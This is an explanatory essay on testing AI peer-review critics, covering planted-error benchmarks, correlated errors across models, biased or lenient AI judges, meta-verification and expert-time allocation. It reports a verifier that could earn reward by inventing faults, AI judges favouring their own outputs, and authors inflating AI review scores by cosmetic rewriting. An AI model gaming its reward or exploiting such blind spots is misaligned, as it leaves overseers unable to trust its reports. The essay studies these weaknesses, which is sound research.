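Even a weak signal, though not proof, may help editors with too few reviewers decide which papers to examine first. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes machine learning models that predicted with 65% to 78% accuracy whether studies would replicate. Prediction markets and surveys of researchers were right only about half the time. AI makes selective reporting easier, and preregistration guards against it.

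But Lee uses the same models to show where this reply fails. The models were trained on 96 psychology studies, and the teams that repeated those studies judged that 39% had replicated. When researchers instead combined the original and new data, 68% of the studies still supported the original claim. A model trained on the teams' judgments is a poor guide to how much confidence a claim deserves when replication is measured by the combined data.

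The reply therefore justifies using a sign to decide which papers to read first, provided someone has measured how well the sign does this. It does not justify rejecting a paper, or calling it true, because of the sign. Hullman would not ban AI from review either, but asks developers to state what each sign should reveal, under what assumptions, and how it should affect a particular decision.

### A ranking of the "top 1%"

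QED Science, the company behind the qed system that Lemberger and colleagues tested, published an AI score before it had good evidence that the score measured quality. In July 2026 it released "The 1%", a list of what it considered the past year's best preprints. Spichak (2026) reports in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that AI agents scored the preprints on originality and validity. The company claimed that the score measured a paper's quality more accurately and with less bias than the rank of the journal that published it.

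A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that the company's white paper did not support this claim. He called the correlations between the score and where preprints were later published "inconsistent and noisy", and criticised the company for not releasing its code. Oded Rechavi, a cofounder, replied that the code was proprietary and that the correlation was decent.

Another researcher, Ran Blekhman, objected that prestigious American institutions came near the top of the list. Rechavi answered that these institutions have more money and more established researchers, and so are more likely to do good work. Either a fair score or one that favoured famous names could produce such a list. Scoring the same preprints with names and affiliations removed would help to show whether the score is biased.

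The company's best evidence comes from 100 preprints for which its score disagreed with where they were published. Experts reached a confident judgment on 70 of them and agreed with the score in just over 64% of those. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 75%. Even a rate of 75% would show only that the score beats journal rank when the two disagree, not that it can pick out the best 1%.

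Lee describes how the journal impact factor, created to help librarians choose which journals to buy, was later used to judge individual articles and authors. Similarly, a tool that finds gaps in a manuscript can be useful to its author even if it can't reliably rank a year's preprints. Rechavi conceded that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it". It would have been sounder to finalize the scores privately, wait for independent replications, and publish the ranking only if high-scoring preprints held up better than the rest.

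## Measuring how often the AI critic is wrong

Testers can measure how often an AI critic is wrong by running it on papers with known faults or by asking experts to judge its criticisms. The test should use the same model, instructions and tools as the real reviews, because changing any of them can change the result a lot.

### Papers with known faults

Planting known errors in papers gives the tester the most control. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. An AI agent made three faulty copies of each paper. Nearly every copy had four errors: one in the mathematics, one in a number, one in a citation and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a slightly misquoted value, to blatant, such as a citation that reversed the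 source's conclusion. A fourth copy had no added errors, so the researchers could also measure false alarms.

The researchers tested 12 reviewing systems on a total of 357 errors. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors after a one-sentence request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6%, mainly because it opens the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in the machine learning papers. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, although the count covered only clear-cut criticisms.

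In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them easily. The final set of 100 included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, so more than 400 of them matched no planted error. Some of those probably described real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked, so the test measures recall but not precision.

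A test with 100 errors is also fairly small. If a critic finds 70 of them, its true recall could plausibly be between 60% and 78%.

It is harder to know whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Only 8% of the contradictions planted for *Beyond Imitation* (2026) were rated as sounding obviously AI-generated, which is reassuring about their wording. But Litvak points out that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so a critic might be best at finding the kinds that matter least. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), Heng Li objects that a similar test on clinical trials had little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. That is a good reason not to treat recall as a measure of review quality, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a result, who mainly wants to know which errors the critic would miss.

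Papers that journals later corrected or retracted contain natural errors. The tester gives the critic the original version and counts how often it names the fault described in the notice. The notice must be newer than the model's training data, and the critic must not be able to find it online. Some retracted papers are unsuitable because their text and files show no trace of the fault, as can happen with carefully invented data. The test also favours errors that people can find, since somebody had to notice each one.

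Expert marking is the most direct way to measure precision, but experts are an imperfect standard. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they accepted most criticisms. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected when most ratings are the same, and it was 0.82. Because the two statistics differ so much, it is worth having two experts mark at least a sample of the criticisms and publishing their disagreements.

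### Why most of a critic's flags can be wrong

A critic that does well on these tests can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The critic flags 70 of the wrong claims, a recall of 70%, and misses the other 30. It also flags 135 of the 900 sound claims, a false-alarm rate of 15%. Only 70 of the 205 flagged claims, or 34%, are wrong.

The critic is still useful. Among the 795 claims it did not flag, 3.8% are wrong, compared with 10% of all the claims. But a reader who rejected every flagged claim would throw out almost two sound claims for each wrong one.

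Precision also depends on how many of the claims are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same critic would catch seven and wrongly flag about 149, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. If 500 were wrong, 82% of its flags would be right. Precision measured on error-filled papers therefore does not apply to careful ones. If AI-written papers contain more serious errors than published human research, as the comparison in *The Economist* suggested, a flag on an AI-written paper is more likely to be right.

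### What a second critic adds

Adding a second critic seems an obvious way to catch the 30 errors that passed. Let *q* be the share of errors that each critic misses, here 0.3. If the critics miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is *q*², or 0.09, which leaves nine errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the chance is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both critics always miss the same errors. With *ρ* at 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, so about 20 errors get through, more than twice as many as with independent critics.

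The second critic also produces its own false alarms. The table compares the results when the reader acts if either critic flags a claim with the results when the reader acts only if both do, assuming that the critics' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Rule for acting on a flag | Correlation | Errors that pass | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
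| One critic | – | 30 | 135 | 34% |
| Either of two critics | 0 | 9 | 250 | 27% |
| Either of two critics | 0.5 | 20 | 192 | 30% |
| Both critics | 0 | 51 | 20 | 71% |
| Both critics | 0.5 | 41 | 78 | 43% |

Acting on a flag from either critic suits a first search, when people will check each criticism afterwards. Requiring both critics to agree saves people time but lets more errors through. Agreement is good evidence only if the critics are fairly independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the critics, more than half of the flags they both raise are still false.

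### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. It finds that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) examines more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

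A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other. Based on their errors, the models together were worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula gives the effective number of votes from *n* judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For 32 judges to be worth two votes, *ρ* has to be about 0.48. If *ρ* is 0.5, no number of judges can be worth more than two votes.

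These were language questions on which people often disagree, so the correlation could be lower for clear errors in papers. Litvak's results suggest that it varies with the type of error. Pooling all 11 systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100, so the systems didn't all catch the same errors. But if they had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven that they all missed were deletions. For example, no system flagged the missing preregistration statement in a paper from which it had been removed.

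*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) offers a different explanation for shared mistakes. Across 27,842 test questions, models agreed far more than chance would predict, but the typical correlation fell to about zero after adjusting for question difficulty. The models may therefore have failed together mostly because some questions are hard for any model. This briefing is weaker evidence than the other studies because outsiders can't reproduce all of its analyses from the released material.

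When two critics miss the same error, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If they missed it because it is hard to see in the manuscript, switching to another company's model may not help, but giving one critic more information might. For example, Skepthical led on citation errors in astrophysics because it opened papers that the other systems were not required to read.

### Nine votes for a rejected paper

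The most direct evidence on groups of AI reviewers comes from *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, preprint, 3 December 2026), which had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the eight models together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even the pooled AI reviews left out between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This fits the heavy overlap between AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues measured.

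The researchers also had AI adjudicators decide which papers to accept. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), all nine adjudicators who read the AI reviews of one paper recommended accepting it, although the conference had rejected it. When adjudicators read the human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. Overall, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

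The comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had used them to make their decisions. A rejection also doesn't prove that a paper is bad, as the disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees showed. The unanimous recommendation may have been right, but changing the reviews turned a unanimous vote into a majority for the other side. Nine votes based on the same set of reviews are therefore much weaker evidence than nine separate readings of the paper.

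When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but did not become more consistent with the human scores. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the group's scores.

Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a five- or seven-model panel could make its answers 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure and slightly more accurate. The removed models were among the six most accurate individually, but they largely duplicated one another. Someone choosing a second critic should therefore look for one that catches errors the first misses, even if it catches fewer in total.

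### AI judges and their biases

Marking thousands of criticisms by hand is slow, so most of these tests rely on AI judges. Zubeldia and colleagues used three, from different companies, to decide whether a review had found each planted error. All three judges agreed on 93.5% of the decisions, but the researchers compared these decisions with a human annotator's on only one paper. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so the high agreement does not show how accurate the judges were.

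AI judges may prefer work from their own model family. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), OpenAI's Sol model chose 320 criticisms from a mixed pool without seeing which model had written each one, and 319 were its own. Sol's criticisms may also have been better, but Sol had supplied the quality ratings too, so the test could not separate quality from self-preference. A judge from another company, like the one King and Worthington used, would have avoided this problem.

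Judges can also be too lenient. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work, compared an AI judge's verdicts on 150 runs with the verdicts two human reviewers agreed on after discussion. The judge matched the reviewers on 94.7% of the runs, and in every other case it passed a run they had failed. The reviewers had already seen the judge's verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement. When the same model graded runs three times, all three grades agreed 98.1% of the time, so repeating the judgment would have exposed few of its mistakes.

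A third problem is that a judge can match human scores for the wrong reasons. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than an individual reviewer's were (0.882 versus 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). But any reviewer that stays near the middle does well on this measure, and the match does not rule out a bias towards certain writing styles. A tester can look for such a bias by changing only the style and checking whether the score changes. Because scores also vary by chance, the tester should have the judge score the unchanged paper twice. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) uses this control to separate the effect of an author's statement about AI use from chance variation in the reviewer's scores.

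A judge with a known error rate can still give a good estimate of an average. When Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to count matching criticisms, it recognised 87.1% of real matches and 96.8% of non-matches in a sample that people had labelled. The corrected share of matches is

(reported share + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1)

If the judge labels 5% of pairs as matches, the corrected figure is 2.1%, because most of those matches are false alarms. If it labels 20% as matches, the corrected figure is also 20%. The correction does not identify which verdicts are wrong, and it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on new material.

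### What a score on PeerReview Bench means

PeerReview Bench, the test that Kim and colleagues built, uses an AI judge to mark criticisms. Its precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge considers correct, highly significant and well supported. Its recall is the share of the best human criticisms, those that met the same standard for two experts, that the AI reviewer also raised. F1 combines the two:

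F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a critic can't score well by making one safe criticism or by objecting to everything. Among 12 models limited to five criticisms per paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best F1, 50.9%, with 75.5% precision and 38.4% recall. GPT-5.4 had higher precision, 93.8%, but only 26.6% recall, so its F1 was 41.4%. With a limit of 15 criticisms, its F1 rose to 58.6%.

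Most of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms passed, but its F1 score was low because it raised fewer than two-fifths of the human reviewers' best points. An F1 of about 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a critic's objections are wrong. The benchmark also gives no recall credit for a real fault that only the AI reviewer found.

The precision figures also deserve some suspicion. In the original study, experts gave full marks to 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms. On the benchmark, which sets the same standard, the AI judge passed 89%. The figures were 53% and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50% and 53% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The papers were not identical, but the gaps suggest that the judge was more lenient than the experts, and much more lenient with some models than with others. The AI judges that Kim and colleagues tried had agreed with individual experts about as often as the experts agreed with one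 another, but a judge can pass that kind of check and still distort a ranking.

Human reviews are also becoming a less reliable standard for judging AI critics. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from an AI-text detector that classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found signs that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both content and wording, though it could not establish how much of this was due to AI. A benchmark built from recent reviews may therefore partly measure how well one AI system agrees with another.

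### Checking whether the reported faults exist

Meta-verification checks each fault that a critic reports, to catch false alarms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it to train DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They trained its critic, which they call a verifier, in several steps.

First, experts scored a set of proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier read each proof, listed its faults and gave it a score. It earned a larger reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

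This left a loophole, because a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing faults that did not exist. The researchers asked experts to rate the verifier's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. They then retrained the verifier, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating so that a correct score with invented faults earned little.

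On a separate set of proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to score well on them, so part of the improvement could reflect the meta-verifier's mistakes. New ratings by experts would be stronger evidence.

Each new layer of checking must itself be shown to be reliable. Readers can trust the verifier more if the meta-verifier is reliable, and the evidence for that is that the meta-verifier learned from expert ratings and agrees with them. The layers provide useful evidence when someone compares one of them with an outside standard, such as experts' marks or errors planted in advance.

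An extra layer can still help a great deal if its task is easier than that of the layer below. Finding a gap in a long proof is hard, but checking whether a particular line contains a reported gap is often much easier. In the example with 205 flags, suppose that a meta-verifier rejects 80% of the 135 false alarms and mistakenly rejects 10% of the 70 real errors. That leaves 63 real errors and 27 false alarms, so precision rises from 34% to 70%. The number of errors that pass also rises, from 30 to 37, because the meta-verifier rejects 7 real errors and can't recover the 30 that the critic missed. Finding more errors requires another critic that searches the paper in a different way.

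### When authors write for the critic

A critic's measured recall no longer applies once researchers have used that critic to revise their papers. Suppose researchers run it on the 1,000 claims before submission and fix the 70 errors it finds. This improves the papers, but if the journal then runs the same critic, it will find few or none of the remaining 30 errors, because it already missed them once. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found no additional errors. The editor would therefore learn almost nothing new from the critic's approval.

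The problem becomes worse if the critic's score decides which papers are accepted. Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They also argue that any automated system must at least preserve the variety of reviewers' views and not raise a paper's score for changes that don't improve the science.

They found that current AI reviewers failed both conditions. On 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to one another in meaning and wording than human reviews were. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Mueller and colleagues later found much better agreement between individual models and people, so the 0.15 figure may not apply to newer models. The AI reviewers failed the other condition because cosmetic rewriting by a language model raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points.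 Many authors already use AI to polish their writing, so scores could rise this way without any intent to deceive. Some authors will also try to manipulate AI reviewers, which is another reason not to base a decision on the score alone.

Baumann and colleagues don't think the two conditions are enough. A system could meet both and still miss most errors, and someone would still have to be accountable for its decisions.

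An AI referee can also entrench its own mistakes. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a referee that accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer to a question, but only some of those that disagree. Suppose the referee is wrong, and 80 of 100 original papers reach the right answer while the other 20 share its mistake. It accepts all 20, so unless it also accepts more than 20 of the 80 correct papers, the wrong answer will be at least as common as the right one in the published literature. This can happen even if no author uses AI.

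Liu and colleagues study how authors and reviewers influence each other over time. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of merit. People and AI systems can do any of these. Let *x* be the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that use proxies. The advantage of each practice over its alternative is

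- *α* + *βy* for acceptance-oriented research
- *γ* + *κx* for proxy assessment

The first expression grows with *y* because proxy reviews favor papers designed to pass them. The second grows with *x* because easily produced papers increase the workload, which makes quick reviewing more attractive. More people adopt whichever practice benefits them more.

For example, with *α* = −2, *β* = 5, *γ* = −3 and *κ* = 5, acceptance-oriented research is more rewarding once more than 40% of reviews use proxies, and proxy reviewing is more rewarding once more than 60% of authors aim mainly for acceptance. If both shares are below these thresholds, the community moves towards exploratory research and careful review. If both are above them, it moves towards acceptance-oriented research and proxy reviewing. If only one is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting shares and how quickly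 each group adapts. The same rules can therefore lead two communities to opposite outcomes, and publication counts may look healthy in both.

Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast. They did not estimate the numbers from a real conference, and the feedback would be weaker if better tools made careful checking easy.

A small reform can fail in this model. If every author in the example aims for acceptance and every reviewer uses proxies, proxy reviewing has an advantage of 2 units over careful reviewing. Rewarding careful reviewers with 1 extra unit leaves proxy reviewing ahead, so nobody has a reason to change. A reward of 3 units puts careful reviewing ahead, and once fewer than 40% of reviews use proxies, authors also start to gain by returning to exploratory work. When the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance also falls below 60%,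 the conference can withdraw the reward and the original incentives will sustain careful review.

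## Deciding what human reviewers should check

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that AI critics make, but they miss errors too and have much less time than an AI system. For human review to be useful, an organisation has to choose which claims its experts will read and what they will look for.

### How many errors human reviewers find

Medical researchers tested human reviewers with seeded errors long before anyone tested AI critics this way. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

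In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30%. Training some of the reviewers during the study made little difference. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also found that training may improve error detection only slightly.

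Reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper had found fewer of its errors than those who did. The fault detected most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A favourable review may therefore mean only that the reviewer missed the problem.

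These rates are well below the 60% to 71% that the best AI critics achieved on planted errors, but the papers and errors were different. Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each find 29% of the errors, and they miss errors independently, together they find 64% (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

### How often human committees disagree

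The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who does the reviewing. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. Two separate committees judged the same 166 papers. One accepted 43 and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result from 2021, with 882 papers. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The committees disagreed on 23% of all papers, whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. The 23% drops to 16% if disagreements over papers the committees marked as borderline aren't counted.

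Acceptance depends on novelty and importance as well as correctness, so these experiments do not measure how well people find errors, but they do show how personal overall judgments are. After accounting for how harsh each reviewer generally was, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Scores were unrelated to later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

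An expert's overall score is therefore a poor final check on an AI-generated result. It is more useful to ask an expert a narrow question, such as whether the comparison was fair or what else could explain the data.

### What checking costs in expert time

Scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for Kim and colleagues, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that speed, checking 200 AI criticisms a week would take one expert about 32 hours, most of a working week.

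Expert reviewers find fewer errors per hour when fewer claims are wrong. The critic in the earlier example flagged 205 of 1,000 claims and was right about 70 of them, so experts checking its flags would spend 28 minutes for each real error they found. If only ten of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same critic would flag about 156, and experts would spend three and a half hours for each real error.

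The 9.5 minutes may be too high for some uses, because the scientists also rated significance and evidence and wrote comments. It is probably too low for someone checking short AI reviews of many papers. The scientists spread the time needed to understand each paper over an average of 36 criticisms, while someone who checks five criticisms on each of 40 papers spreads it over only five.

Large conferences can divide the checking among many people. If each AI review made five criticisms, checking the reviews of all 22,977 papers at AAAI's 2026 conference would take about 18,000 hours. That is roughly ten years of full-time work for one person, but about 40 minutes for each of the conference's 28,000 committee members. A journal or agency with a few specialists can't spread the work this way.

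### Whether agents will outgrow human checking

Mo (2026) estimates in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The estimate assumes that human checking capacity stays the same, and it is based on measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months, and then every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years contain eight or nine doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one.

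The weakest step is treating the length of a task as a measure of output. An agent that can finish a month-long project instead of a day-long one may still produce a single paper. Output could also grow faster than task length, since people can run many copies of an agent at once. The assumption about human capacity is doubtful too, because software can take over some of the work. For example, students who used FactReview's report found more problems in about a quarter of the time.

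Submission counts have grown much more slowly than Mo's range implies. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), published in *Management Science*, reports that submissions to the journal rose by 22% between 2024 and 2025, a rate that would multiply them by 2.7 in five years. Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in the two years to September 2026, which would multiply them by almost six in five years. These counts leave out unsubmitted results, such as internal analyses at a company or agency. In *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, the blogger elmerdata, who once studied how US agencies run peer review, calls Mo's exact numbers speculative but accepts the direction.

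Even a small rise in submissions can overwhelm reviewers who are already busy. In the model in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the average time to a decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of papers a journal can handle in a month and *λ* is the number it receives. If a journal can handle 100, a rise in submissions from 80 to 95 makes decisions take four times as long, and a rise from 80 to 99 makes them take 20 times as long. Real journals don't work as a single queue, but they too must accept long delays or review papers less carefully as they near capacity.

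### Reducing automation bias

Automation bias can waste the available expert time. If a reviewer agrees with an AI report without looking closely, the organisation doesn't get an independent second opinion.

The closest controlled evidence is a randomised experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, in which AI-assisted teams found less than half as many major errors as human-only teams. Automation bias could explain this, but so could time lost to using the chatbot.

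People don't always follow AI advice. Baumann and colleagues describe a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. That figure doesn't show whether the changes improved the reviews. Researchers could test for automation bias directly by giving some reviewers AI reports with known false criticisms and known omissions, then comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw no AI report.

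*Fighting Fire with Fire* uses a mathematical model to show why the amount of reliance matters. Each reviewer's assessment is a blend of the reviewer's own view and the same AI report, which gets a weight of *w*. The error in the average of *m* reviewers then has a variance of

*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*H*/*m*

where *A* is the variance of the AI report's error and *H* is the variance of one reviewer's own error. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because they all absorb the same AI error.

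In one of the paper's examples, three unaided reviewers have a variance of 0.48. The journal replaces them with two reviewers who each have 50% more time and also read an AI report that is less accurate than either of them (*A* = 2, *H* = 1.2). The variance falls slightly, to 0.46, if they give the report a weight of 20%, but rises to 0.65 if they give it 50%. With these numbers, the new arrangement is better only when the weight is between about 15% and 31%, and an editor can't set that weight directly. These results also depend on the AI report being as likely to be too generous as too harsh. An AI critic that regularly overlooks missing material would do more damage.

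The most direct remedy is for experts to write down their own judgment of the main claims before opening the AI report, then record any later changes. This keeps their first judgments independent and lets the journal count how often experts replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one after reading the report, but it takes longer. To save time, *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes giving reviewers the AI report from the start, together with the authors' reply but without a recommendation to accept or reject. It also suggests withholding the report for a random set of papers so that the journal can measure its influence. Judging first seems worth the extra time for results that people will act on, and the quicker arrangement may be good enough for routine ones.

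Random deep audits cover the claims that nobody questioned. In the earlier example, 30 wrong claims remained among the 795 that the critic did not flag. If an expert picked 50 of the 795 at random and checked them thoroughly, the sample would have about an 86% chance of including at least one wrong claim. If the audit found none, the error rate among the unflagged claims would probably be below 6%.

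*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way* (2018) uses a simulation to argue that such audits could improve research at a reasonable cost. It also considers audits that look for specific mistakes, since auditors often can't tell directly whether a finding is false. For example, one project compared 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals with their original plans and found that 58 had reported different outcomes from those planned.

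Making people responsible by name may help less than expected. Godlee and colleagues asked some of their reviewers to sign their reports. Those who signed found an average of 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who the authors were, and those who did not sign found 2.1 or 1.9, but the differences were not statistically significant. Signing a whole report doesn't commit a reviewer to having checked anything in particular. Mo proposes instead that a specific person should be responsible for verifying each AI contribution. An auditor can test a statement such as "I compared the reported accuracy with the log of run 14", but whether such statements make people more careful remains to be shown.

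### Where to spend expert hours

Mo suggests three levels of review: automated checks for everything, human inspection of flagged items and random samples, and full human review for high-stakes claims. The earlier example of two critics whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 shows what the middle level involves. The hours in the table assume 9.5 minutes per claim.

| Critics' verdict | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong | Hours to check all | Expert time per wrong claim |
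|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 137 | 59 | 43% | 22 | 22 minutes |
| Only one flags it | 136 | 21 | 15% | 21 | 1 hour |
| Neither flags it | 727 | 20 | 3% | 115 | 6 hours |

The last row is optimistic, because judging a specific criticism is quicker than searching a claim for an unknown fault. The experts would also miss some errors. Even so, the differences are large enough to support a simple order of work:

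1. Check every claim that would lead to serious or irreversible harm if it were wrong, whatever the critics concluded.
2. Check the claims where the critic has a known weakness, and ignore its silence on them.
3. Check the claims that both critics flagged, then those that only one flagged.
4. Keep a fixed share of the time for random audits of the rest.

Reviewers should first consider how much harm an error would do, because this can outweigh a large difference in the probability of error. If two claims take equally long to check, one with a 3% chance of being wrong deserves more attention than one with a 43% chance if an error in the first would do 20 times as much harm.

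The second step depends on what tests of the particular critic have shown. With current AI critics, an expert should look for missing controls, undisclosed exclusions and demands that make no sense in the field. The expert should also check interpretations, because they were the least reliable statements in the test of Kosmos. Experts seldom need to check arithmetic or whether references exist, because software does this well.

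With 60 hours for these 1,000 claims, a team could spend 10 on the first two steps, 43 on the flagged claims and 7 on random audits. If 10 hours don't cover the high-stakes claims, the team should take time from the claims that only one critic flagged. It should not cut the random audits, because they are the only part of the plan that could reveal unknown weaknesses in the critics.

### Replacing reviewers or assisting them

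People who agree that AI reviews are useful still disagree about how many human reviewers a paper needs. The case for replacing most of them is based on the poor record of human review, the shortage of reviewers and the strong results of recent models, such as those of King and Worthington. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) comes close to this position. It predicts that AI will replace the tedious part of reviewing, not the reviewers, but raises the question of whether a paper would need more than one human expert if a machine handled verification and the expert judged significance and fairness. *Fighting Fire with Fire* makes the more modest argument that two reviewers with AI assistance could match three without it if the AI report is good enough.

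Others want AI reviews in addition to human ones. Kim and colleagues take this view because the AI reviewers they tested had different strengths and weaknesses from the human ones. *Rejoinder* (2026), which discusses an experiment in asking authors to rank their own papers, argues that AI tools should support better human reviewing, for example by spotting reviews that are unusually thin or inconsistent, or reviewers whose expertise doesn't match the paper. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

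A third position is that people must make the final decision because their judgments vary more independently than those of AI models. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, provide evidence for this premise, although their paper is about AI scientists, not who should decide on papers. They asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models converged on similar ideas. They attribute this partly to training that rewards answers people prefer, which tends to favour the consensus.

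Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but they doubt that asking more AI systems would correct errors as well as criticism and replication attempts by other scientists do. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a pattern in a crystal that accepted theory ruled out, and who won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. But human experts were also hostile to it for years, so the example supports having many separate judges more than it supports human judgment itself.

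Cortes and Lawrence point out that varied errors can prevent a whole system from consistently rejecting one type of paper. Suppose each of three journals rejects a sound paper half the time. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject only one sound paper in eight, but if they follow the same AI verdict, all three will reject half of sound papers.

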